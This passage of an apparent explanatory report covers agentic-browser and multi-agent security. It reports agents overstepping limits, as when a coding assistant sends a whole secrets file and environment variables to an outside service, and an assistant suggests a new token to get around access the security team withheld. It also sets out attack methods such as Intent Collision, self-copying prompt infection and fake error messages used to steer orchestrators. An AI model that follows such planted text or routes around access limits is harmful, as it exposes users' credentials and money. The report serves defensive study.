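Wang and colleagues then had a second language model repeatedly rewrite the attack text, observe the agent's response and keep the versions that came closest to a leak. On Reddit pages, this raised the rates for BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 to between 0.31 and 0.73. The low rates under the hand-written attack are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker with time to experiment could achieve. In a smaller test on saved copies of real pages, the hand-written text produced rates between 0.40 and 0.98 with GPT-5.4, so the results do not seem to depend on artificial pages.

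The evidence on commercial browsers is more limited. The researchers had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran each combination of source and sink only three times, compared with 100 times for the open-source systems. Three runs are too few to give a precise rate, but combining the results for all ten kinds of source gives a more reliable estimate. Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked the data in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms and in 20 of 30 on Reddit. These tests used only the hand-written attacks.

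To test for passive violations, Wang and colleagues put a source page in a frame inside a sink page, then asked BrowserOS to summarise everything and write the summary into a box on the sink page. It copied private data across every time (a rate of 1.00) with all three models tested. But this result applies to a layout in which the user's own request covers the framed page, and many sensitive sites refuse to appear in frames. The researchers saw no passive violations when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained planted text.

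### Labels that follow the data

One defense is to scan sink pages for planted text before the agent acts on them. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors, and none had both a low miss rate and a low false-alarm rate. WebSentinel missed at most 1 percent of the malicious pages but flagged between 6 and 44 percent of the clean ones, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed between 41 and 64 percent of the malicious pages. Such detectors would not help against passive violations, which involve no planted text.

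Their own defence, SOPGuard, tracks where data came from and leaves aside whether a page looks suspicious. They built it into BrowserOS, where it works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with a label giving the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new from that text, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard works out which stored items it used and passes on their labels.
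3. Before the agent writes into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels on the text with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard stops the action and shows the user the origins involved, with buttons to approve or deny it.

The second step, which Wang and colleagues call label propagation, is the difficult one. An ordinary browser can label a piece of data once, because a script requests the data as it stands. An agent may read three salaries on a payroll site, calculate their average and type a number that appeared on no page. That number still reveals something about the payroll data. If an item *d* comes from stored items *a* and *b*, SOPGuard gives it the labels of both:

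*L(d) = L(a) ∪ L(b)*

For a page with origin *o*, SOPGuard raises a warning if *L(d)* contains any origin other than *o*.

A cautious version could attach the origin of every page visited to everything the agent writes. It would miss less, but it would warn a user who read the news and then updated an entry on the payroll site with data from that same site. SOPGuard avoids this by prompting the agent's own model to list the items it used. Wang and colleagues compared these lists with human labels, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 with data from two to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate, so the method may not suit weaker models.

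SOPGuard reduced the rates of both passive and attacker-induced violations on the benchmark to 0.00. Tasks took 2.07 to 5.79 percent longer, and the extra model calls cost money, but BrowserOS's performance on ordinary tasks showed no statistically significant loss.

Because the model assigns the labels, an attacker could trick it into assigning the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 further cases by planting text meant to make the model label the data as coming from the sink page. Hand-written versions barely raised the violation rate. Versions refined over many more attempts raised it slightly, and the researchers accept that stronger attacks may exist.

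The count of zero violations also depends on how a violation is defined. Wang and colleagues treat a transfer that the user approves as one the user made by hand, because they want to permit useful transfers, such as sending a friend the delivery address from an order. But a user who approves a malicious transfer without reading the warning still loses the data, and the researchers report no test of how people respond to the warnings. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which users overlooked warnings and grew tired of frequent requests for permission.

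SOPBench also measures only data written into a page, so it does not count a password that an agent leaks by opening a web address containing it. SOPGuard runs its check when the agent uses tools that write text into pages, so its results do not show how it would handle such a leak.

Trail of Bits proposed a blunter rule that does cover outgoing requests. The browser would keep a list of the origins in the agent's context. The agent could make requests freely if the list was empty, contact only the listed origin if there was one, and make no requests if there were more. This rule doesn't need a model to work out which text came from where, or a user to approve anything. However, it would be awkward for everyday tasks, because an agent that had read the prices at two shops could not then place an order at either.

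### PleaseFix and Intent Collision

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes full attacks on five agentic browsers, including the three for which Roesner and Kohlbrenner had found no working injection. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, published its first findings, on Comet, in March 2026 and a wider set at the Black Hat security conference in August.

The name PleaseFix refers to ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message persuades a person to paste a harmful command into their computer. PleaseFix targets an agent instead. Zenity calls its method Intent Collision. Planted text presents the attacker's goal as part of the user's request, and the agent combines the two into one plan. For example, when a user asks Comet to accept a meeting, the invitation makes a visit to another site look like a step in accepting it. Trail of Bits used the same disguise when it presented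 a mailbox as part of an article.

| Zenity's name | Browsers | What the attacker achieved | Response, where Zenity gives one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Site Scripting | Claude in Chrome | Copied Gmail messages, shared the user's Google Drive and took over Slack, X and Claude accounts | None given |
| PerplexedBrowser | Comet | Read files on the user's computer, and took over a 1Password account | Perplexity blocked access to local files and added other controls |
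| GrandTheftAtlas | ChatGPT Atlas | Sent phishing messages to WhatsApp contacts, and placed an Amazon order on the user's card | OpenAI acknowledged the risk |
| Agent127 | Comet, Gemini in Chrome, Edge | Took control of the user's computer through Comet and Gemini, and corrupted a database through Edge | None given |
| HistoryFixing | Gemini in Chrome, Edge, Atlas | Deleted cloud servers through Gemini, leaked browsing history through Edge, and opened a private code repository through Atlas | None given |

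Zenity calls these attacks "zero-click", but most of them need the user to give the agent a task, such as summarising an inbox. HistoryFixing also needs the user or the agent to click, which plants false entries in the browsing history. The agent later treats these entries as facts about the user.

The attack on Claude used the ability to run JavaScript that Roesner and Kohlbrenner had singled out. It began with one malicious email and a request to summarise the inbox, and Zenity says it worked even in the mode that asks before acting. The results for Edge suggest that safety ratings can quickly become outdated. In early 2026, the replies the Washington researchers got from Edge's agent indicated that it could not operate a page at all. By August, Zenity had used an agent in Edge to damage a database. Either Microsoft had added capabilities to the agent or Zenity had tested a different mode.

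Zenity has a commercial interest in these demonstrations and gives no success rates. They show that each outcome was possible on a particular version of a product, but not how often an attack would succeed against ordinary users. Their results agree with those of Brave, Trail of Bits and the two university groups, which makes the general weakness hard to dismiss.

### The 1Password vault

A signed-in agent can inherit access to the user's password manager, as the finding on 1Password shows. 1Password normally requires both a password and a long Secret Key to sign in on a new device, so a stolen password alone is not enough. In September 2025 Perplexity announced a partnership that brought 1Password's browser extension to Comet. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* reports that the extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours by default and that it automatically signed the browser in to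 the web version of the vault.

The attacker sent a calendar invitation with text planted below the meeting details. When the user asked Comet to deal with the invitation, the agent opened the user's 1Password vault, displayed a stored password and sent it to the attacker by opening a web address. It then told the user that the meeting was settled. In a second version, the agent changed the 1Password account password to one the attacker had chosen, and sent the attacker the account's email address and Secret Key. Neither version required breaking 1Password's encryption or bypassing its sign-in checks. A second factor at login would have kept the attacker out of the account in the second version, but the first version would still have leaked passwords from the open vault.

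Zenity reported the attack to Perplexity and 1Password on 3 November 2025. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that the attack did not reveal a vulnerability in its own product and attributed the risk to AI-assisted browsing. But it added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask users before filling in a password. In February 2026, Perplexity improved its detection of injections, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let users block the agent from chosen sites.

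Zenity considers the site block the strongest of these measures because it works regardless of how the model interprets its input. It would have stopped the whole attack, but the user has to add each site by hand. 1Password's new protections were also off by default when Zenity published its account. Users who kept the default settings therefore still depended on Comet's improved detection and confirmation requests.

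Fixed limits can also fail if they are too narrow. After Perplexity blocked Comet from opening local files, Zenity got past the block twice by writing the file address in a different form. The block stopped only the reported route, and the agent still followed planted instructions.

### What vendors call intended behaviour

The attacks on Atlas began with a comment under a popular post on X. The user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, and the comment sent the agent to Zenity's website. From there, the agent went to WhatsApp, where it sent a phishing message to every contact, or to Amazon, where it added items to the basket and changed the delivery address.

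Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* rates Atlas the best defended of the browsers the firm tested. Most of its protections relied on a model to judge whether a page or action looked harmful, and Zenity got past all of those. One limit in the program's code did stop Atlas from pressing Amazon's final purchase button. The agent instead asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus treated the request as the customer's and placed it.

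OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report in February 2026 and described "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments", but it issued no patch. According to SecurityWeek, the attack uses the browser's main function of reading web content and acting on it across sites where the user is signed in. Zenity presented the research on 5 August, four days before OpenAI's Atlas browser was due to stop working.

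Zenity (2026) writes, without naming the vendors in either group, that some responded to the wider set of findings with quick patches while others treated the behaviour as intended. In *PleaseFix*, Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury (2026) criticises the underlying powers as "design choices, not vulnerabilities". He says developers chose to let Atlas work across origins, Comet open local files and Claude run scripts on any site, and then relied mainly on the model's training to prevent misuse.

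Vendors can reasonably argue that users want agents to work across sites for tasks such as planning a trip, but this argument is weaker for some specific powers. Few people who ask an agent to add a meeting to their calendar need it to open a password vault. Perplexity's site block and Atlas's limit on purchases show that a developer can remove one power and leave the rest of the agent working.

### How an ordinary web flaw became control of an agent

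In March 2026 the security firm Koi disclosed a flaw in Anthropic's Chrome extension that attackers could exploit without disguising their instructions. Koi's *ShadowPrompt* traces the flaw to the extension accepting messages from any address ending in claude.ai, including subdomains that served only supporting files. The same-origin policy would have kept those subdomains separate from the main site because their host names differ.

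One of those subdomains hosted software from another company, Arkose Labs. BeyondMachines' *Anthropic Patches "ShadowPrompt" Vulnerability in Claude Chrome Extension* explains that Arkose Labs had updated its main components but left older versions online, one of which contained an XSS flaw. A hostile website could use that flaw to run a script with the trusted subdomain's origin. Xcitium Threat Labs' *Critical Zero-Click Prompt-Injection Flaw Discovered in Claude Chrome Extension* reports that the script then sent the extension a prompt, which the extension passed to Claude without telling the user.

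In this case, a script flaw on a subdomain full of supporting files was enough to control an agent that could work in all the user's open sessions. Such a flaw would normally give an attacker little of value. According to Koi, any website could have stolen a Gmail access token, read the user's Google Drive, exported their chats with the model or sent email in their name, without a click. The prompt arrived through a channel that the extension trusted, so training the model to distrust instructions in web pages would probably have helped little.

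To fix this flaw, Anthropic changed the extension to accept messages only from the main claude.ai domain, and Arkose Labs blocked access to the old files on 19 February 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that another flaw, ClaudeBleed, disclosed in May 2026, let a Chrome extension with no declared permissions give commands to Claude, which carried them out in the user's signed-in sessions.

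## How credentials leak from agents and how their reach can be limited

In the attack that made Atlas place an Amazon order, the attacker never saw a password or session cookie. In the 1Password attack on Comet, the attacker got a password that would work from another computer, even after the user closed the browser. An agent can also expose a credential without being attacked, for instance by saving a password in a file that later becomes public. The remedy depends on which of these happened.

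| What happens | Who can use the access | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker steers the agent inside a live session | The attacker, but only through the agent | Stopping the agent and signing out |
| An attacker obtains a credential and uses it elsewhere | The attacker, from any computer the service accepts | Revoking the token, or changing the password or key |
| The agent exposes a credential with no attacker present | Anyone who can read the copy | Rotating the secret and correcting the setup that exposed it |

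Revoking a credential means making the service refuse it. Rotating a secret means issuing a new one and cancelling the old one. Closing a browser tab does neither, so the session cookie often stays valid. Signing out ends the attacker's access through that session, but planted text left in the user's inbox or the agent's memory may redirect the agent again after the next login.

### BioShocking: a password taken from an open session

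In June 2026 LayerX, which sells browser security, published a test in which five agentic browsers (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome gave login details to an attacker. LayerX called the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose hero has been brainwashed into obeying a phrase.

The attack worked in four steps:

1. The user opened the attacker's page and asked the agent to win the puzzle on it.
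2. The puzzle rejected correct answers and rewarded wrong ones, such as 5 for 2 + 2, and the agent began to answer accordingly.
3. The puzzle told the agent to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirected to the employer's repository on GitHub, where the user was signed in.
4. The agent copied a username and password from the repository and gave them to the attacker's page to finish the game.

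The login details were for SSH, a common way to control a server from another computer. None of the six agents objected to the last step. According to eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI*, the repository was a mock-up with credentials in plain text, so no real server was at risk.

According to LayerX, an agent that accepts the game's false arithmetic stops applying its safety rules. That may be right, but the firm does not report testing a page that made the same request without the puzzle. The redirect may have mattered as much, since the instruction did not mention GitHub. LayerX also does not say how many attempts it made, so the test shows that all six products could fail, but not how often.

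LayerX reported the attack to OpenAI, Perplexity, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma in October 2025, and to Anthropic in January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic's patch failed, and the other three did not reply. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, said that Infosecurity had contacted the vendors but included no responses. The Next Web inferred in *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* that most of the products might still be vulnerable.

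Signing out of GitHub would stop the agent from reading more of the victim's repository, but the attacker could still log in to the server until the employer changed the SSH password. LayerX recommends that agents ask for confirmation before they read from a signed-in account. That might well have worked here, because someone playing an arithmetic game has little reason to expect a request to copy from GitHub. If the employer had kept the password out of the repository, the attacker would have got some code but no way into the server.

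### Secrets that leak without an attacker

A coding agent usually sends the contents of the files it reads, including any passwords in them, to a model on another company's servers. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes such a case, which NordLayer, a network security firm, made public in November 2026.

A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file containing an access token for GitLab, a site for storing code. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant needed only the GitLab token, but it read the whole file and sent it to the outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks.

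Later, the assistant worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they start, and developers often keep secrets in them. The assistant then acknowledged that it had "leaked secrets" and recommended rotating them.

TechRadar reports no misuse of these credentials. The AI service may have handled them responsibly, but the firm could no longer control every copy. Rotating the credentials would have made the old copies useless, but if the firm had left the project's instructions unchanged, the assistant could have sent out the new ones in its next session. The firm also needed to store the GitLab token where the assistant could use it without reading the other credentials. The evidence comes from NordLayer's own monitoring product,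 AI Scout, so NordLayer had a commercial interest in publicising the case.

A search of GitHub by the security firm Apiiro suggests that coding agents also expose secrets through their settings files. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission to run a command and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the command in a settings file, including any password in it. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro found such files in 103,617 public repositories, and that 1,994 of these (about 2 percent) exposed a total of 2,539 secrets. The secrets included administrator keys for cloud services and the owner password for a medical records database.

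Claude Code tries to prevent this by telling Git, the software that tracks changes to code, to ignore the settings file. But that rule is stored on the developer's own computer and isn't copied with the project, so someone working from another copy can still publish the file. Claude had co-written the change to the file in 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Cybernews describes as exposing real secrets. Anthropic told Cybernews it was looking into ways to prevent this.

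Developers also leaked secrets long before they had agents. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026). That total covers all causes. Leaks of credentials for AI services rose by 81 percent, which probably reflects wider use of those services as well as careless handling of keys.

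### The theft of Drift's OAuth tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many firms keep their sales and support records. In August 2025 an intruder used stolen tokens to take data from Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

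Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that, according to the company, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded material from it and added a guest user. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens. The theft did not begin with prompt injection, and the intruder did not need to mislead the chat agent. When CyberScoop covered the company's statement, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

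Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces how the intruder used the tokens. The intruder exported records from Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, then searched them for further credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys and passwords. The intruder also used tokens for Drift's email connection to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens.

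Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of the theft from its Salesforce account. The intruder first logged in on 12 August and spent several hours on 14 August studying how the support system worked. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what had happened. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Neither Salesforce nor Salesloft warned the company until 23 August, six days after the export.

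Customers had pasted secrets into some of those support cases. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It rotated them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them. Revoking Drift's token would not have protected the accounts those 104 tokens opened, because each token was a separate credential.

The damage depended on what each customer had connected to Drift. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce, which it said greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce records were unaffected, though Drift's email connection had exposed one account. These are the companies' own findings, but they fit Google's description of the tokens, which let an intruder reach only the accounts a customer had linked.

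### Moltbook's exposed keys

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. Each registered agent receives an API key that identifies it to the site. In January 2026, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz found that they could read the keys of every agent in the database, about 1.5 million.

This exposure did not begin with prompt injection either. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site used Supabase, a database service for websites. The key that connected the site to its database was visible in code that every visitor's browser downloaded. A developer can safely publish that kind of key if the database has rules about which rows each visitor may read, but Moltbook had no such rules. According to Fortune (2026), anyone on the internet could read from and write to the site's core systems without logging in. The founder had said that AI wrote all of the site's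 code.

The database also contained about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included OpenAI API keys in plain text. Someone with an agent's Moltbook key could post as that agent. In *Agents run amok*, Okta, which sells identity software, gives the example of using a popular agent to promote a cryptocurrency scam.

The researchers also found that anyone could change existing posts. Wiz confirmed this by changing a live post after Moltbook's first fix had blocked some read access but no write access. An attacker could have planted instructions in posts for agents to read, so the exposure could have led to prompt injection, although prompt injection did not cause it.

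Moltbook closed the last hole about three hours after Wiz contacted its maintainer. Wiz does not report that anyone else had copied the data, though another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same mistake. Securing the database could not disable any keys already copied. Moltbook would have had to replace its agents' keys, and only OpenAI or the keys' owners could cancel the OpenAI keys.

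### How much access a credential gives

A credential can do more damage if it opens more systems or stays valid for longer. For a rough upper bound on exposure, multiply the number of systems *n* by the hours *h* for which the credential works:

*E = n × h*

Suppose a firm gives its accounts agent one key that opens five systems and lasts 90 days. Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so the bound is 5 × 2,160, or 10,800 system-hours. For a token that opens one system and expires after an hour, the bound is one system-hour. The table shows the effects of fewer systems and a shorter lifetime separately.

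| Credential | Systems | Hours valid | System-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for everything, for 90 days | 5 | 2,160 | 10,800 |
| A key for one system, for 90 days | 1 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| A token for everything, for one hour | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| A token for one system, for one hour | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are illustrative. They measure how long an attacker could use a copied credential, but not how much harm the attacker could do in that time. The export from Cloudflare took less than four minutes, so an attacker with a fresh one-hour token could have completed it. But this attacker came back several times over five days, and a one-hour token taken on the first visit would have expired long before the export.

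It would have expired for good only if the thief could not renew it. OAuth often uses an access token, which gives access to the account, and a longer-lasting refresh token, which lets the application obtain new access tokens without asking the user. The Drift intruder stole both kinds. An access token that lasts an hour offers little protection if a refresh token valid for 90 days is stored beside it, because the thief can keep obtaining new access tokens. This puts the thief in the second row of the table instead of the last.

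The bound also doesn't apply to an attacker who steers the agent without copying a credential. As long as the agent keeps renewing its tokens to do its work, the attacker can keep using them through the agent.

### A separate identity for each agent

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on how firms should give agents less access for less time, and how they should track that access. The work began with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February concept paper for NIST by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST asked industry and government how to identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision.

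NIST followed this with a blog post in August. *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that NIST's first concern was users who hand their own credentials to an agent. If the payment agent in the accounts office logs in as the bookkeeper, the bank's records attribute every payment to the bookkeeper, and an investigator may not be able to tell which ones the agent made. The firm also cannot shut out the agent without locking out the bookkeeper.

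Giving the agent its own API key solves those problems, but the key still has to be stored somewhere, perhaps in the kind of file that leaked in the NordLayer case. Workload identity is a way to avoid this. A workload is simply a running program, and SPIFFE, an open standard that NIST mentions as a possible basis for agent identity, lets a program prove what it is without storing a password. For the payment agent, it would work like this:

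1. The firm registers the agent and describes how to recognise it, for example by the server and system account it runs under.
2. When the agent starts, it asks a local identity service for its credentials.
3. The identity service checks the running program against the description. The agent presents no secret at this stage.
4. If the details match, the service issues a signed document that names the agent and expires soon, and replaces the document before it runs out.
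5. Other systems check the signature and apply whatever permissions the firm has given to that name.

A thief who copied the firm's configuration files would find no lasting key for the agent. SPIFFE is better suited to servers that a firm controls than to a browser on somebody's home computer. @IT notes that it is still unclear how a service should tell a person from an agent when the users are consumers. SPIFFE also cannot detect a hijacking. A payment agent that has started to follow a stranger's instructions is still the same program on the same server, so it passes every check.

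### Delegation that records both user and agent

An agent with its own identity often still has to act for a particular person. If the payment agent used only its own name, the bank would know which program sent the money but not who had asked for the payment. OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020, can put both names in one token:

1. The bookkeeper signs in and receives a token.
2. The payment agent sends that token to the firm's authorisation server, together with proof of its own identity, and asks for a token for the bank's system.
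3. The authorisation server checks whether this agent may act for the bookkeeper at the bank, and within what limits.
4. It issues a new token that names the bookkeeper as the user and the payment agent as the actor, with its own permissions and expiry time.
5. The bank's system checks the token and records both names with the payment.

The firm can then let the bookkeeper approve refunds but prevent the agent from approving them on the bookkeeper's behalf. However, the same standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the user. If the firm chooses that option, its records will again not show the agent's involvement.

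Longer chains, in which an orchestrator calls a subagent that then calls another service, are harder to handle because each step can lose some of the information about who asked for what. Subagents that inherit all the orchestrator's permissions make this worse. NIST's August post lists Transaction Tokens, a newer mechanism that carries the original authorisation along the chain. In the accounts office, the last service could then receive a record that the request began with the bookkeeper and concerned one particular invoice.

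### Permissions limited to one task

OAuth permissions are often broad, such as "read mail" or "make payments". A firm can narrow them with Rich Authorization Requests, another mechanism on NIST's list. The payment agent could then request permission to pay £4,000 to a named supplier for a named invoice. If planted text led the agent to try to pay someone else, the bank's system would refuse the request.

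Agents also need limits on the tools they connect to. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets agents use outside tools and data through small programs called MCP servers. Its authorisation rules build on OAuth. For a remote server, the agent's software sends the user to an authorisation server to sign in and approve the connection, then receives a token meant only for that MCP server. The MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other service. If it calls another service itself, it must use a separate token rather than pass on the agent's. These rules prevent a token for a calendar tool from also giving access to the payroll system.

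However, MCP makes authorisation optional, and the OAuth rules apply to servers reached over the web. Servers on the user's computer usually take credentials from environment variables, where the assistant in the NordLayer case found its second batch of secrets. MCP servers can also ask the user for extra information during a task, which is called elicitation. @IT reports that the protocol's developers warn against requesting sensitive data this way, because a malicious server could collect passwords.

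Narrow permissions help only if the agent has no wider route to the same data. NordLayer described a second incident, in which a company's MCP connection kept an AI assistant out of pages on Confluence, a system for internal documents. An employee, who may only have wanted to finish a task, asked the assistant whether a new API token would get around this. The assistant said it would, and the token gave it access that the security team had tried to withhold. Firms therefore have to control who can create tokens as well as what each token allows.

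A firm can also make a stolen token harder to use. With a method called DPoP, the agent's software signs each request with a private key, and the service accepts the token only with a matching signature. Someone who finds the token in a log cannot use it without that key. Another restriction, which Cloudflare recommends, is to accept connections only from approved internet addresses. If Cloudflare's Salesforce account had applied that rule to Drift, the intruder's logins from rented servers would probably have failed.

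### Secrets kept out of the model's context

A model rarely needs to see a password to use the account it opens. The software around the model can store the secret and add it to a request after the model has chosen what to do:

1. The model asks for an action, such as fetching this month's invoices from the accounting system.
2. A separate program, often called a broker, checks whether the agent may perform that action.
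3. The broker adds the credential and sends the request.
4. It removes any secret from the reply and returns the rest to the model.

With this arrangement, the NordLayer engineer's assistant could have used GitLab without opening the configuration file. Planted text cannot make a model reveal a password it never received. Moving passwords to a vault does not provide this protection if the agent can open the vault and read them, as Comet could with 1Password.

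Other tools scan text for secrets before it reaches the model. GitGuardian offers one for Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. It checks what the developer types and what the agent is about to read or run, and blocks the step if it finds a secret. It also scans the output afterwards, but by then it can only warn the user that a secret has leaked.

Scanners find API keys more easily than passwords in commands, because an API key often starts with a known prefix followed by a long random string, while a password may look like an ordinary word. Apiiro found that two widely used scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, mostly missed such passwords in Claude Code's settings files. A scanner is therefore a weaker safeguard than a broker, but a developer can add a scanner without rebuilding the agent.

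### Revocation before the thief arrives

Automated attackers have made slow revocation more dangerous. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. An attacker's AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found a secret belonging to an application, and used it to sign in to the application's account on Microsoft's cloud. The agent began taking data from a store of keys and passwords five minutes after the search started, so an owner who responded the same afternoon would have been hours too late.

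Deleting the secret from the code would not have been enough, because Git keeps earlier versions of every file. To test whether an agent would look through them, GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave an agent access to it. The agent found eight in every run where it investigated, including an Amazon key that a developer had added and then removed in the next change. The model refused to use the keys, so the test covers only the search. The result suggests that developers should revoke a leaked secret before cleaning up the code.

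When an OAuth token leaks, the firm has to revoke the refresh token as well as the access token. Some services keep accepting a revoked access token until it expires because they check only its signature, not whether the issuer still considers it valid. A short token lifetime limits the damage in that case. The firm then has to find and rotate any other secrets the thief could have read, as Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to do.

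This is much easier if the firm already knows which agents exist and what each can open. Cloudflare had to disconnect all the outside services linked to its Salesforce account and issue new secrets for each. It now rotates those secrets every week, which disables old copies that nobody has noticed but would not stop a thief who acts in five minutes.

### What a hijacked agent can still do

Suppose the accounts office adopts all these measures, so the payment agent has its own identity and its token names the bookkeeper, works only at the bank, and expires after an hour. The false invoice with a stranger's bank details can still succeed, because making payments is the payment agent's job. Narrow permissions prevent this only if they also restrict payments to a fixed account number for the supplier, and the agents that read email cannot change that number.

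Asking a person to approve each payment may help, but people tire of frequent requests, as the NIST post also warns. The Claude Code settings files contain passwords partly because developers chose not to be asked again. NIST suggests defining in advance what an agent may do, which it calls a "flight plan", and stopping the agent if it departs from it. The accounts office could allow payments to existing accounts without a prompt and require a phone call to the supplier whenever the bank details change.

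On 27 October 2026 NIST published ten principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for each agent to have its own identity, minimal access that expires and can be revoked, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. They also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. NIST says preventing a confused deputy attack takes several of these measures together, including access decisions made by fixed rules.

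NIST acknowledges that existing standards do not yet meet all ten principles. More than 600 responses to the concept paper helped shape the principles, and NIST plans demonstrations and a practical guide. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still open for comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) For now, a firm can give the payment agent a one-hour token but must decide for itself which payments the agent may make within that hour.

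## How a compromise spreads from one agent to another

The payment agent in the accounts office never opens an email, so an attacker who wants to misuse it has to get text through the agents that work before it. At each handover, the text loses some of the signs that it came from a stranger.

### From a stranger's email to a payment

Suppose the false invoice also claims that someone in accounts has already confirmed the new bank details by phone. The text could travel as follows:

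1. The mail agent reads the email and writes a summary with the supplier's name, the amount, the new account number and a note that the change is confirmed.
2. The orchestrator receives the summary as the result of a task it had set, and tells the ledger agent to update the supplier's record.
3. The ledger agent saves the new account number in the shared memory.
4. The orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay the invoice. The payment agent looks up the account number and sends the money.

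The mail agent has little access, but its summary determines where the money goes. The summary leaves out the sender's address and any clumsy wording, and the payment agent gets its request from the orchestrator. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) describe this as laundering in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, because the attacker's request arrives as the output of a trusted agent.

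A developer can tell an agent to ignore instructions on web pages, but a payment agent that ignored instructions from its orchestrator couldn't do its job. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, add that genuine and planted requests reach an agent through the same text channel.

An attacker's text can pass between agents in at least four ways.

| Route | What the next agent receives | Example in the accounts office |
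|---|---|---|
| Relayed message | A summary, error report or request | The mail agent's summary contains the false account number |
| Shared memory | An entry that several agents read | The false number is still on file when next month's invoice arrives |
| Inheritance | The context, tools or permissions of the agent that created it | A new subagent for overdue invoices starts with the stranger's text in its context |
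| Forged approval | A claim that someone has already checked the action | The summary says that accounts confirmed the change |

### Relayed messages

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) presents planted text that copies itself from agent to agent like a computer virus. The text instructs each agent to drop its own task and repeat the text in its output. It also assigns jobs to agents with particular tools and includes a space where agents add data as it spreads. In the data theft test, an agent that reads documents passes the text on, an agent with database access adds personal records to it, and a coding agent writes a program that sends the records out.

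The researchers tested self-copying text on chains of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 120 user requests that involved emails, PDFs and web pages. For comparison, they also planted text that contained an instruction for the first agent to pass on but did not copy itself. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, this simpler text rarely got beyond the second agent. The self-copying text spread further, but it succeeded about 20 percent less often than when all the agents shared a full message history, because one agent that failed to repeat it broke the chain.

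GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at recognising and ignoring the attack, yet the attack compromised GPT-4o more often overall. GPT-3.5 Turbo often garbled the planted text or failed to act on it, while GPT-4o copied it accurately and followed its instructions. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason to test both how often a model is fooled and what it does afterwards.

Triedman and colleagues showed that injected text can spread a compromise by changing which agent works next, without copying itself. Agents send each other results and status reports, such as an error message or a note that a step is complete. The orchestrator uses the status reports to choose the next agent. In the simplest attack, the user asks to see the contents of a file. The file agent reads it and returns the attacker's text, which looks like a permissions error and says that the file will open only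 if someone runs it as a program. The orchestrator then passes the file to an agent that can run code. That agent runs the file, which gives the attacker control of the user's computer.

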